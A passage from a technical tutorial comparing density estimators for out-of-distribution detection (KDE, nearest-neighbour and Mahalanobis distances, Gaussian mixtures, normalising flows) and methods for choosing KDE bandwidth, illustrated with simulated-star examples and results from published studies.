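| Star 2,800 K hotter than average, ordinary line | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Star of average temperature, line 10 Å too wide | 0.0006 | 46 |
| Threshold that flags 1% of simulated stars | 3.0 | 4.2 |

In the original units, the detector flags the hot star and passes the one with the implausible line, because 10 is tiny compared with a bandwidth of 300. After scaling, it passes the hot star and flags the other.

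Scaling each feature separately still leaves correlations. Whitening removes them too, by computing

$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training features. The dusty star from the previous section, whose colour reads 1,000 K low while its lines read correctly, shows the difference. If one only scales the two temperatures and uses $h = 0.3$, the bumps are about 300 K wide and blur the 141 K spread of the difference between them. The dusty star's score then drops by 2.6, short of the 3.2 needed to flag it at a false-positive rate of 1%. After whitening, the drop is 23 and the threshold 4.2.

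Whitening rescales every direction to the same spread, including directions in which the simulations barely vary. Rounding errors in those directions can then dominate the score, so it is safer to drop the directions or set a minimum spread.

### One density per channel

Distances become less useful as features are added. Take 100,000 training points from a whitened Gaussian and count those within one standard deviation of the centre, the densest place there is. With two features there are about 39,000, with five 3,700, with ten 17, and with twenty almost certainly none. Bumps narrow enough to describe the data then no longer overlap, and wider bumps blur it. (The count is less discouraging if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, as the oil-pipeline data did.)

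Erdil and colleagues avoid the problem with their separate one-dimensional densities. If $\hat p_c$ is the density of the average activation $f_c(x)$ of channel $c$, with its own bandwidth, the final score is a weighted sum over all channels in all layers,

$$S(x) = \sum_c \alpha_c\, \hat p_c\big(f_c(x)\big).$$

The weights $\alpha_c$ come from logistic regression, which needs both in-distribution and OOD examples. The OOD examples are training images perturbed slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in a hundred classes, recall on one OOD collection ranged from 48% to 92% depending on the strength of the perturbation. Someone with a simulator could use deliberately altered simulations instead, which would at least resemble gaps between simulation and real data that might occur.

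To find out what made the method work, they separately varied whether they estimated a density for a whole layer or for each channel, and whether they used a Gaussian or a KDE. The table gives the recall for the CIFAR-100 network.

| OOD images | Whole layer, Gaussian | Whole layer, KDE | Each channel, Gaussian | Each channel, KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84% | 76% | 88% | 83% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 76% | 66% | 86% | 92% |
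| LSUN (scenes) | 71% | 72% | 95% | 96% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 71% | 67% | 93% | 94% |

Most of the gain comes from splitting the layer into channels, and KDE adds only a little. Splitting does not always help, because with CIFAR-10, KDE on whole layers did slightly better than KDE on channels for all four collections.

The method's advantage over KDE on raw data is much clearer. For a network that outlines structures in brain scans, KDE on the scans themselves had an AUROC of 0.17 for detecting scans from another site. This is far worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar scans tended to get higher densities than the familiar ones. The channel method reached 0.97, though each test set covered only 21 patients.

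Separate densities ignore how channels depend on each other. Erdil and colleagues write that the logistic regression takes this dependence into account, but it can do so only in a limited sense. Suppose two channels are each symmetric around zero and nearly always equal. The inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same two densities, so they get the same score whatever weights the regression learns, although the second combination never occurs in training. The weights can favour informative channels and stop redundant ones from counting twice, but they can't detect a strange combination of ordinary values, such as the dusty star's.

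The sum also limits how much one channel can contribute. Once a channel's density is practically zero, moving the input further away in that channel barely changes the sum, whereas a sum of log-densities would keep falling. The limit protects against a single noisy channel, but it also makes an extreme value in just one channel easy to miss.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another way to cope with more features is to let the width of the neighbourhood vary. Let $r_k(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th closest training point. The ball of that radius around $z$ holds $k$ of the $n$ training points, a share of $k/n$, and has volume $c_d\, r_k(z)^d$, where $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, it is about the share divided by the volume:

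$$\hat p_k(z) = \frac{k}{n\, c_d\, r_k(z)^d}, \qquad \log \hat p_k(z) = -d \log r_k(z) + \log\frac{k}{n\, c_d}.$$

The last term is the same for every input, and the first falls as $r_k$ grows. Sorting inputs by nearest-neighbour distance therefore puts them in the reverse order of this density estimate. Any threshold on the density corresponds to a threshold on the distance, so a detector can use the distance without computing the density. The galaxy score in the previous section is of this type, with $k = 8$.

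When the KDE bandwidth $h$ is very small, the closest training point dominates the sum, so the score depends only on the distance $r_1$ to that point. When $h$ is much larger than all the distances, expanding the exponentials shows that the score depends only on the distance from the mean of the training data. KDE with a moderate bandwidth therefore lies between nearest-neighbour distance and, on whitened features, the Mahalanobis distance described below.

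Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the distance to the last layer of features before a classifier's output, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. They first divided each feature vector by its own length, so that only its direction counted. (The argument above still holds on the resulting sphere, because the area around a point also grows with the radius.) The average recall over five OOD collections was 69%, against 62% for the Mahalanobis distance in the same features. The average hides an uneven contest:

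| OOD images | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 75% | 91% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 75% | 32% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 74% | 94% |
| Textures | 72% | 77% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 49% | 17% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five collections, but it missed most of the OOD images on the other two. Nearest-neighbour distance did better overall because it never failed so badly, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

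The method makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data, but it assumes that distance in the feature space reflects similarity and that every kind of valid input has more than $k$ close examples. If a class has 30 simulations and $k$ is 50, the 50th neighbour of a typical member belongs to a different class and may be far away, in which case the detector flags that member. Near-duplicates in the training set cause the opposite error, since 50 copies of one simulation give any input near them a small distance to its 50th neighbour, even if the input is out of distribution.

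As with KDE, a direct search costs an amount proportional to $n \times d$ and requires storing every training point. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even for billions of images. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove the dependence on $n$ altogether. They use random Fourier features, which turn a vector $z$ into $M$ cosines $\phi(z)$ of random projections, chosen so that

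$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) \approx \phi(z)^\top \phi(z_i).$$

The method then applies principal component analysis to these cosines and uses the length of the remainder as the score. With a network trained on ImageNet, the average recall was 51%, against 46% for nearest-neighbour distance and 13% for the Mahalanobis distance.

The same trick is too inaccurate for KDE here. It would reduce the average over training points to one stored vector, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(z_i)$, but the approximation error is around $1/\sqrt{M}$ everywhere, or 3% of a bump's height for 1,000 cosines. Far from the training data, the true value is many orders of magnitude smaller than that, so the score would be mostly noise for the out-of-distribution inputs it is meant to detect.

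### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training features by their mean and covariance matrix alone:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

If the features follow a Gaussian, the log-density is $-D(z)^2/2$ plus a constant, so the distance gives the same ranking as the density. For a classifier, the usual score is the distance to the nearest class mean, with $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The computation per input is proportional to $d^2$ and does not depend on the number of training examples.

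Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data form one ellipsoid, or one per class. Suppose a simulator produces equal numbers of two kinds of star, whose values of some feature centre on $-5$ and $+5$, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single ellipsoid fitted to both kinds has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1. An input at 0, where there are practically no simulated stars, then has a distance of 0 and looks more typical than an input at 7.5, which is on the edge of one group but has a distance of 1.5.

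The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate when there are many features, since it has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, demonstrated this with artificial Gaussian data. They fitted the mean and covariance to $n$ points, then compared the distances of those points with the distances of fresh points from the same Gaussian. The squared distance averages exactly $d$ for the fitted points, but for fresh points it is about

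$$\frac{d\,n}{n-d}.$$

With 2,000 features and 5,000 examples, the number of CIFAR-10 images per class, the distances are about 45 for the fitted points and 58 for new in-distribution inputs. A threshold taken from the fitted points would therefore flag nearly all of those new inputs. Setting the threshold on a calibration set, which is data kept out of the estimate, corrects the false-positive rate but does not restore the lost sensitivity. Maciejewski and colleagues found that OOD inputs stood out only at distances above 62, or above 50 with 20,000 examples.

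They conclude that estimation errors make the method ineffective for OOD data close to the training data. Judging by their figures, the number of features seems to be a bigger problem than estimation error. In one test, the OOD points were centred eight standard deviations from the training mean in 2,000 dimensions. The measure of separation rose from 39 with 5,000 examples to 154 with 50,000, but it also grows with the square root of the number of points compared. After correcting for this growth, the two values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75. Even a perfectly known covariance would give only 0.76, because random variation in 2,000 directions hides most of the shift.

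Estimation error does determine the result when there are hardly more examples than features. With 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, still had an AUROC above 0.8.

The usual remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. One can use a single covariance matrix for all classes, keep only the diagonal (which scales each feature separately), or use plain distance to the class mean. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these variants on two networks and found no single best one.

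| Training images | OOD images | Plain distance | Diagonal | Shared covariance | Covariance per class | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 55% | 14% | 54% | 41% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 42% | 36% | 24% | 38% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 12% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 14% |

The diagonal version has the lowest recall for house numbers with one network and the highest with the other. The two networks differ in both architecture and training images, so the table can't show which difference is responsible.

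People who train on simulations can often run the simulator again to get more examples, an advantage over those who train on photographs. With ten times as many examples as features, the squared distance of new points is only 11% too large.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture replaces the single ellipsoid with $K$ of them:

$$\hat p(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j).$$

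Here $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$ is a Gaussian density with its own mean and covariance, and the weights $\pi_j$ sum to one. KDE is the extreme case with one component per training point, all round and of equal width. Mixtures easily handle the two kinds of star above. A later section describes how robotics researchers use them to rank control policies.

The user has to choose $K$. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, tries eight values from 1 to 128 and picks one by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit to the training data and penalises extra parameters. Ten components with full covariance matrices in 384 dimensions already have about 743,000 parameters. The fitting procedure improves an initial guess step by step, so different starts can give different mixtures. A component can also shrink onto a few points unless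 the user sets a minimum width.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) uses a mixture to detect unfamiliar situations for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The method first reduces the features to 64 principal components. Scoring an input with the fitted mixture then takes $K$ distance calculations, regardless of how many training examples there are. The paper also tries nearest-neighbour search, which slows down as the training set grows.

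That paper's score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component, not the log-density, and the two can disagree strongly. For example, if one of two equally common groups in 64 dimensions is half as wide as the other in every direction, typical members of the wider group have a log-density lower by $64\log 2 \approx 44$, because the group spreads over more volume. A density threshold low enough to accept them also accepts inputs up to about 12 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow group, whose members lie around 8 away. A threshold on the distance to the nearest component is equally strict for both groups. The distance also does not depend on how common each group is, which is often desirable if the simulator's user chose the mix of examples arbitrarily.

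### Normalising flows

A normalising flow can describe curved shapes that would take a mixture many components. If $g$ is its reversible mapping and $q$ the simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, the density is

$$\hat p(z) = q\big(g(z)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $g$ stretches or squeezes volume near $z$. Training adjusts the network to make the training features as probable as possible. Because $g$ is continuous and can't split a connected region into separate pieces, a flow that maps to a single Gaussian tends to leave thin bridges of density between separate groups.

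In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained flows on the features of existing image classifiers. With an ImageNet classifier, the flow detected images of textures with an AUROC of 0.98. The best competing method, ReAct, which works from the classifier's outputs after capping unusually large activations, reached 0.90. On photographs of plants and animals from classes outside ImageNet, the flow scored 0.82 and ReAct 0.96, and on two collections of scenes the flow trailed by a similar or larger margin. The flow was thus good at detecting images that look nothing like the training data, but worse at detecting subtle differences.

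As the flow fitted the training features better, it also gave OOD features higher densities. In one run with CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.84 after a thousand passes through the data. The best stopping point varied with the OOD images and came long before the fit to held-out training data began to worsen, which is the usual sign to stop. Cook and colleagues used a single pass for all their main results, whereas *MOOD* trains its flow for 200 passes. A single pass is a reasonable convention, but a user without OOD examples cannot check it.

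A more accurate density model is not always a better detector. Residual flows are among the most accurate density estimators of their type, but they only matched the simpler Glow architecture on images of house numbers and did worse on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.80 against Glow's 0.86.

### How much the choice of estimator matters

In several of these studies, changing the features made more difference than changing the estimator. Sun and colleagues gained 7 percentage points of recall by replacing the Mahalanobis distance with nearest-neighbour distance. Training the network with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together raised the recall of nearest-neighbour distance by 20 points.

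Dividing feature vectors by their length had an even larger effect on the flows. It raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.86 when Cook and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100. They explain that the length of a classifier's feature vector mostly reflects its confidence, so a very clear picture of a cat can have a feature vector of unusual length and get a low density. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that makes the same change. With a different ImageNet network, however, the flow's AUROC for scenes fell slightly. For hand-made statistics, the length may itself reveal a gap, for instance if every line in a real spectrum is too strong by the same factor.

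How tightly the features cluster also seems to matter, but the evidence conflicts. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, Cook and colleagues found that flows detected textures better when images of the same class had similar features, with a correlation of 0.72. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) concludes that center loss, a training term that pulls each class's features towards their centre, hurts OOD detection, and it favours a multi-scale Mahalanobis distance. They may both be right if tighter clusters help only until training removes the differences that a detector needs.

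Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato (2026) argue in *Proto-LeakNet* that the choice of estimator hardly matters. Their network identifies which of ten image generators produced a picture of a face, and they use a KDE of its features to reject pictures from other generators. Plots of the features, coloured by KDE score, Mahalanobis distance or a score from the classifier's outputs, show nearly the same separation between known and unknown generators.

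This is weak evidence, however. The study's AUROC of 1.00 comes from a diagnostic setting in which the network applies one of its processing steps only to pictures from known generators. A real detector couldn't do that without already knowing which pictures those were. With the same processing for all pictures, the AUROC was 0.57. The near-identical plots presumably come from the diagnostic setting too, where the gap is so wide that any sensible estimator would find it. Giusti and colleagues still have a sound reason to prefer KDE for their problem, because each generator forms its own cluster and a single Gaussian can't represent ten clusters.

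Astronomers who publish large catalogues can include several measures and let readers choose between them. In *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning*, Shen, Speagle and Ho (2026) trained a network on about 298,000 real spectra from four surveys and applied it to over three million. For each spectrum, the catalogue lists three measures computed from the network's 384 features: the Mahalanobis distance, the density under a mixture of ten Gaussians, and the score of an isolation forest. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the features at random, and an unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits.

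Shen and colleagues warn against relying on the Mahalanobis distance alone, because the features aren't Gaussian and because distances in high dimensions tend to become alike. They also convert each of the three measures to a percentile among reference spectra to put them on a common scale. In one check, they kept only spectra below the 99.5th percentile of distance, above the 2.5th of the forest score and above the 0.5th of the mixture density. Together these cuts would remove between 2.5% and 3.5% of the reference spectra, depending on how much they overlap. They don't measure which of the three best finds spectra with wrong results, so combining them is a precaution.

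A good start for a simulation-trained model is to compute two quick-to-compute scores in the same features, such as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances. Inputs that only one of them flags often show which assumption fails. Those flagged only by the nearest-neighbour distance may lie in a gap between groups, while those flagged only by the Mahalanobis distance may belong to a small group far from the mean. The limits in the table below are rough and follow from the calculations and experiments above.

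| Estimator | Number of features | Training examples | Shape of the data | Cost per input | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Up to about 10, more if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface | Thousands or more | Any, if the groups have similar widths | Grows with the training set | Blurs narrow structure |
| KDE per channel | Hundreds or thousands | Thousands | Any, if unusual values matter more than unusual combinations | Grows with the training set or subset | Misses strange combinations of ordinary values |
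| Nearest-neighbour distance | Tens to hundreds | Many more than $k$ of every kind | Any | Grows with the training set, less with approximate search | Flags members of rare classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Any number well below the number of examples | At least ten times the number of features | One ellipsoid, or one per class | Fixed | Passes inputs in gaps between groups |
| Mahalanobis distance, diagonal | Any | Hundreds or more | One ellipsoid with uncorrelated features | Fixed | Misses broken correlations |
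| Gaussian mixture | Up to several tens | At least ten times the number of features in every component | Several separate groups | Fixed | Depends on the number of components and the starting guess |
| Normalising flow | Tens to thousands | Tens of thousands or more | Curved and connected | Fixed, after training | Misses subtle differences, and longer training can make it worse |

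## Choosing the bandwidth

As the bandwidth $h$ grows, a KDE shifts from measuring distance to the nearest neighbour to measuring distance from the mean, so $h$ changes which inputs look unusual as well as how smooth the density is. The usual rules for choosing $h$ are designed to estimate the density accurately, not to detect OOD inputs.

### The two limits

Let $r_i$ be the distance from an input's features $z$ to training point $z_i$, and $r_1$ the smallest of these distances. Apart from terms that are the same for every input, the density score is the logarithm of the sum of the bumps. Multiplying it by $-2h^2$ and taking out the largest bump gives

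$$-2h^2 \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i^2/(2h^2)} = r_1^2 - 2h^2 \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-(r_i^2 - r_1^2)/(2h^2)}.$$

The sum on the right lies between 1 and $n$, so the last term is at most $2h^2\log n$. As $h$ goes to zero, this term vanishes, leaving $r_1^2$. Two inputs can swap places relative to the nearest-neighbour ranking only if their values of $r_1^2$ differ by less than $2h^2\log n$.

For large $h$, every exponent is close to zero and $e^{-a} \approx 1 - a$. The average bump is then

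$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i^2/(2h^2)} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2h^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert z - \mu\rVert^2 + V}{2h^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training points and $V$ their average squared distance from it. Since $V$ is the same for every input, only the distance from the mean affects the ranking.

Suppose six training examples have a single feature, with values −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two other inputs have values 0 and 1.4. The input at 0 lies between the two groups of examples, exactly at the mean but 0.9 from the nearest example. The input at 1.4 is only 0.3 from the nearest example but 1.4 from the mean.

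| Bandwidth | Score of the input at 0 | Score of the input at 1.4 | More unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40.2 | −4.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 1.4 |

The order switches at $h \approx 0.78$. Which order is right depends on whether real inputs can fall between the two groups. If they can't, the input at 0 is the suspicious one. If the simulator sampled two settings of a continuous quantity, a value in between may be harmless, and 1.4 lies outside the simulated range.

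### Rules that aim at an accurate density

A wide kernel blurs the density, which causes an error proportional to $h^2$. A narrow one averages over few examples, and the variance of the estimate grows as $1/(nh^d)$ with $d$ features. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) balances the two by minimising their combined squared error, which up to constants is

$$h^4 + \frac{1}{n h^d}.$$

The error is smallest when the bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. The constant depends on the curvature of the true density, which is unknown. Most bandwidth rules differ in how they set that constant.

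Scott's and Silverman's rules assume that the data are Gaussian. On features with a standard deviation of 1, they set

$$h_{\text{Scott}} = n^{-1/(d+4)}, \qquad h_{\text{Silverman}} = \left(\frac{n(d+2)}{4}\right)^{-1/(d+4)}.$$

Silverman's version keeps the constant for Gaussian data and Scott's drops it, which changes the bandwidth by at most 8%. For a single feature, Silverman also proposed a more cautious rule of thumb, which Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2025), in *SD-KDE*, use as their baseline:

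$$h = 0.9\,\min\!\left(\hat\sigma,\ \frac{\text{IQR}}{1.34}\right) n^{-1/5}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. A few extreme examples inflate $\hat\sigma$ but barely change the IQR.

Plug-in methods estimate the curvature from the data instead of assuming a Gaussian. Jones, Marron and Sheather (1996) compared several selectors and recommended a plug-in method as the most reliable overall. The SAS manual page *Bandwidth Selection* lists it as the default for single features. Its weakness is that estimating the curvature requires a preliminary bandwidth.

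Cross-validation tries many bandwidths and checks each against examples left out of the estimate. Least-squares cross-validation estimates the integrated squared error directly. Cross-validated likelihood maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat p_{-i}(z_i),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}$ is the density estimated without example $i$. This favours the estimate that makes fresh examples from the simulator most probable.

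On the six examples, these rules differ by a factor of nearly seven:

| Rule | What it optimises | Bandwidth | More unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | Squared error if the data were Gaussian, without the constant | 0.77 | 0 |
| Silverman | Squared error if the data were Gaussian | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| Silverman's rule of thumb | The same, with protection against extreme examples | 0.69 | 0 |
| Least-squares cross-validation | Estimated squared error on these data | 0.17 | 0 |
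| Cross-validated likelihood | Log-density of left-out examples | 0.12 | 0 |

Scott's and Silverman's rules rank the two inputs in opposite order of unusualness, although the two scores are nearly tied at both bandwidths. The first three rules give wide kernels because they treat the two groups as one broad Gaussian. The documentation for SciPy's widely used *gaussian_kde* warns that it tends to oversmooth data with several groups.

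Cross-validated likelihood adapts to the groups, but a single isolated example can make it choose far too wide a bandwidth. A seventh training example at 3 would be 1.9 from its nearest neighbour, so any narrow kernel would give it an extremely low log-density when it is left out. The best bandwidth would jump from 0.12 to about 1.4, and the input at 1.4 would become the more unusual of the two inputs. A simulator that occasionally produces an extreme object can cause the same problem in a real detector. A useful check before relying on this rule is to remove the most isolated 1% of examples and see whether the bandwidth changes.

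### Letting the bandwidth vary

One bandwidth can't suit both a dense group and a sparse one. Debian's copy of a SciPy tutorial, *kernel_density_estimation.rst*, shows this with a density that has one wide peak and one narrow peak. Halving Scott's bandwidth gives a somewhat better fit, but using a fifth of it smooths too little.

An adaptive KDE gives every training example its own bandwidth. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes a version called the variable kernel method, in which the width is proportional to the distance from the example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

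$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h_i^2)^{d/2}}\, e^{-\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2/(2h_i^2)}, \qquad h_i = c\, r_k(z_i).$$

This rule gives every kernel a similar number of neighbours. It does not optimise anything by itself, so the user still has to choose $k$ and $c$, for instance by cross-validated likelihood.

Adaptive bandwidths have a drawback for OOD detection. Far from the data, nearly all of the density comes from the widest kernels, which belong to the most isolated training examples. One unusual simulation can therefore make a large surrounding region look more familiar than it should. Capping the bandwidth $h_i$ limits this effect.

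### Accurate densities and good detectors

Integrated squared error hardly depends on the tails, where a detector most needs an accurate ranking. A standard Gaussian has a density of about $10^{-4}$ at four standard deviations and $10^{-6}$ at five. An estimate that swapped those values would rank the two inputs in the wrong order but add only about $10^{-8}$ to the error. Cross-validated likelihood penalises low densities much more heavily, but only where the simulator produces examples, so it gives no information about how to rank inputs elsewhere.

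When examples of both groups exist, one can tune the bandwidth for the task itself. Richards, Nichol and colleagues (2004), in *Efficient Photometric Selection of Quasars from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*, did this to separate quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, from stars using four colours. They first tried least-squares cross-validation on each group separately, but it was too slow with about half a million training stars, so they chose the two bandwidths together to maximise classification accuracy on left-out objects. The best value was 0.15 magnitudes for both groups, which classified 94.5% of the quasars and 97.9% of the stars correctly. They also note that tuning a classifier is statistically easier than tuning a density.

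An OOD detector has no second group, so Erdil and colleagues use their perturbed training images as one here too. They set the kernel width for each channel from distances to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. To choose $k$, they hold out some training images, perturb a copy of each, and pick the $k$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x \in \text{held-out}} \hat p(x) - \sum_{x' \in \text{perturbed}} \hat p(x')$$

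from the candidates 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50.

The criterion is closer to the real goal than squared error is, but the answer depends on the artificial outliers. Suppose a channel's activations follow a standard Gaussian, the training set is large, and the perturbation shifts every activation by $\delta$. The kernels in the paper all have height 1 whatever their width, and the average difference between the two groups works out as

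$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{2+h^2}}\left(1 - e^{-\delta^2/(2(2+h^2))}\right).$$

The criterion is largest at $h = 1$ for small shifts and at $h \approx 1.9$ for a shift of 5. Scott's rule would give a bandwidth of 0.18 for the 5,000 images that Erdil and colleagues used. The candidate values of $k$ may not allow kernels wide enough to maximize the criterion, but the calculation shows that the optimal kernel is wider for stronger perturbations. If the kernels integrated to one, the narrowest would always score highest in this example.

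Erdil and colleagues have some evidence that their perturbed images resemble real outliers. They tested each channel separately on the perturbed images and on four collections of OOD photographs. In all five tests, the early channels separated these images from in-distribution ones poorly, and the later channels separated them well. But the photographs in all four collections are OOD because they show different subjects. A missing absorption line or a wrong noise level may affect different features, and there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation designed to raise the network's error to resemble either.

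Simulations with added dust or changed noise would again be more relevant. A bandwidth chosen with them will suit those effects but may not suit an effect nobody thought of. It is therefore safer to use artificial outliers to rule out bandwidths that fail badly than to pick the one that scores highest.

### The same rule in scikit-learn and SciPy

Software can change the bandwidth without the user noticing. In scikit-learn 1.7.2, *_kde.py* computes Scott's rule as `n ** (-1 / (d + 4))`, where `n` is the number of examples and `d` is the number of features. It computes Silverman's rule from the same two numbers alone. It uses the result directly as $h$, in whatever units the features have. By default, it uses neither rule and sets $h = 1$.

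SciPy uses the same two formulas but multiplies the data's covariance matrix by the square of the factor, so its bumps stretch along the directions in which the data vary, as if the user had whitened the features first.

With 100,000 stars and two features, the factor is 0.147. If one feature is a temperature in kelvins with a standard deviation of 1,000, SciPy's kernel is 147 K wide in that direction. Scikit-learn's is only 0.147 K wide, which makes it practically a nearest-neighbour detector. If the features are instead relative brightnesses with a standard deviation of 0.01, scikit-learn's kernel is 15 times as wide as the data, and the detector ranks inputs by their distance from the mean. The blog post *Fixing KernelDensity's handling of data variance in scikit-learn* demonstrates the problem on samples with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10. SciPy's estimates were reasonable for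 all three, but scikit-learn's were reasonable only for the sample with a standard deviation of 1.

Scaling or whitening the features before calling scikit-learn solves the problem of a bandwidth rule that ignores the spread of the data. Principal components need this step too, since the first may vary a hundred times as much as the last. A quick test is to multiply all the features by ten and refit. If the fitted bandwidth stays the same, the rule ignores the spread.

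### What many features do to the bandwidth

Scott's rule barely responds to the number of examples when there are many features. For 100,000 examples and 150 features,

$$h = 100{,}000^{-1/154} = e^{-11.51/154} \approx 0.928.$$

With a million examples, $h$ would be 0.914. Halving it would take $2^{154}$ (about $2 \times 10^{46}$) times as many examples. Silverman's rule gives 0.906. The white dwarf study also uses Scott's rule.

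The scores themselves become very low. A Gaussian bump is highest at its centre, where it reaches $(2\pi h^2)^{-d/2}$, and an average of bumps can't exceed the height of one. Therefore

$$\log \hat p(z) \le -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi h^2) = -75 \times \log(2\pi \times 0.928^2) \approx -126.6.$$

An input could reach this value only if every training example had exactly its features. A low value therefore doesn't indicate an unusual input, and according to a comment in scikit-learn's code, values will be low for high-dimensional data. The threshold of −10 that worked earlier for a single feature would flag every input here.

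In 150 dimensions, a bandwidth of 0.93 standard deviations is narrow. Two random points from a whitened Gaussian are typically about 17 apart, and even the closest of 100,000 training points is about 14 away from a typical new input, or 15 bandwidths. That closest point usually contributes more to the sum than all the others together, so the score is about −245 and the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by nearest-neighbour distance. One might as well compute that distance directly, since its values are easier to interpret.

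The estimate is also inaccurate as a density. Silverman calculated how many examples are needed, with the best possible bandwidth, to estimate the density at the centre of a standard Gaussian with a relative mean squared error below 0.1, or a typical error below about 32%. The lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality* instead calculate how many examples with $d$ features give the same error bound as 100 examples with one feature. Ignoring constants, that number is $100^{(d+4)/5}$.

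| Number of features | Silverman's sample size | Same error bound as 100 examples with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 19 | 251 |
| 3 | 67 | 631 |
| 4 | 223 | 1,585 |
| 5 | 768 | 3,981 |
| 6 | 2,790 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 43,700 | 63,096 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 398,107 |

Each additional feature multiplies the values in both columns by roughly two to five. Silverman's figures are also too low for this purpose, because they apply to the highest point of a smooth, single-peaked density, and relative errors are larger in the tails.

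Experiments suggest a similar limit. Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, tested a method that chooses a separate bandwidth for each feature. When every feature mattered, it performed poorly with more than five features, even with 100,000 examples. They believe all classical kernel methods have the same difficulty.

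*A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (2017) explains that no estimator can improve faster than this with $n$ in general, unless the density is smoother than the theory usually assumes. But this rate may be too pessimistic. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that data with many features often lie near a curve or surface of much lower dimension, as the oil-pipeline measurements did. The relevant $d$ is then closer to the dimension of that curve or surface. Scott's rule instead sets $d$ to the number of columns, so it can choose far too wide a kernel for such data.

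### Recent methods

Epstein and colleagues reduce the blurring instead of choosing a better bandwidth. They move each training point a short step towards higher density, by $h^2/2$ times the gradient of the log-density, and then apply KDE to the moved points. In theory, the squared error falls as $n^{-8/(d+8)}$ instead of $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, though even the better rate is very slow with 150 features. On mixtures of two Gaussians with one feature, using the true gradient and 50,000 examples, the error was about a tenth of that with Silverman's rule. On a two-dimensional spiral, using a gradient that a neural network had learned from the data, the method did only about as well as Silverman's rule.

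Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, choose a bandwidth specifically for anomaly detection. If all pairs of points closer than some distance are linked, and that distance slowly increases, separate groups of points merge at certain distances. Their algorithm, lookout, takes its bandwidth from these merging distances. The original version sorted them and used the value just below the largest gap.

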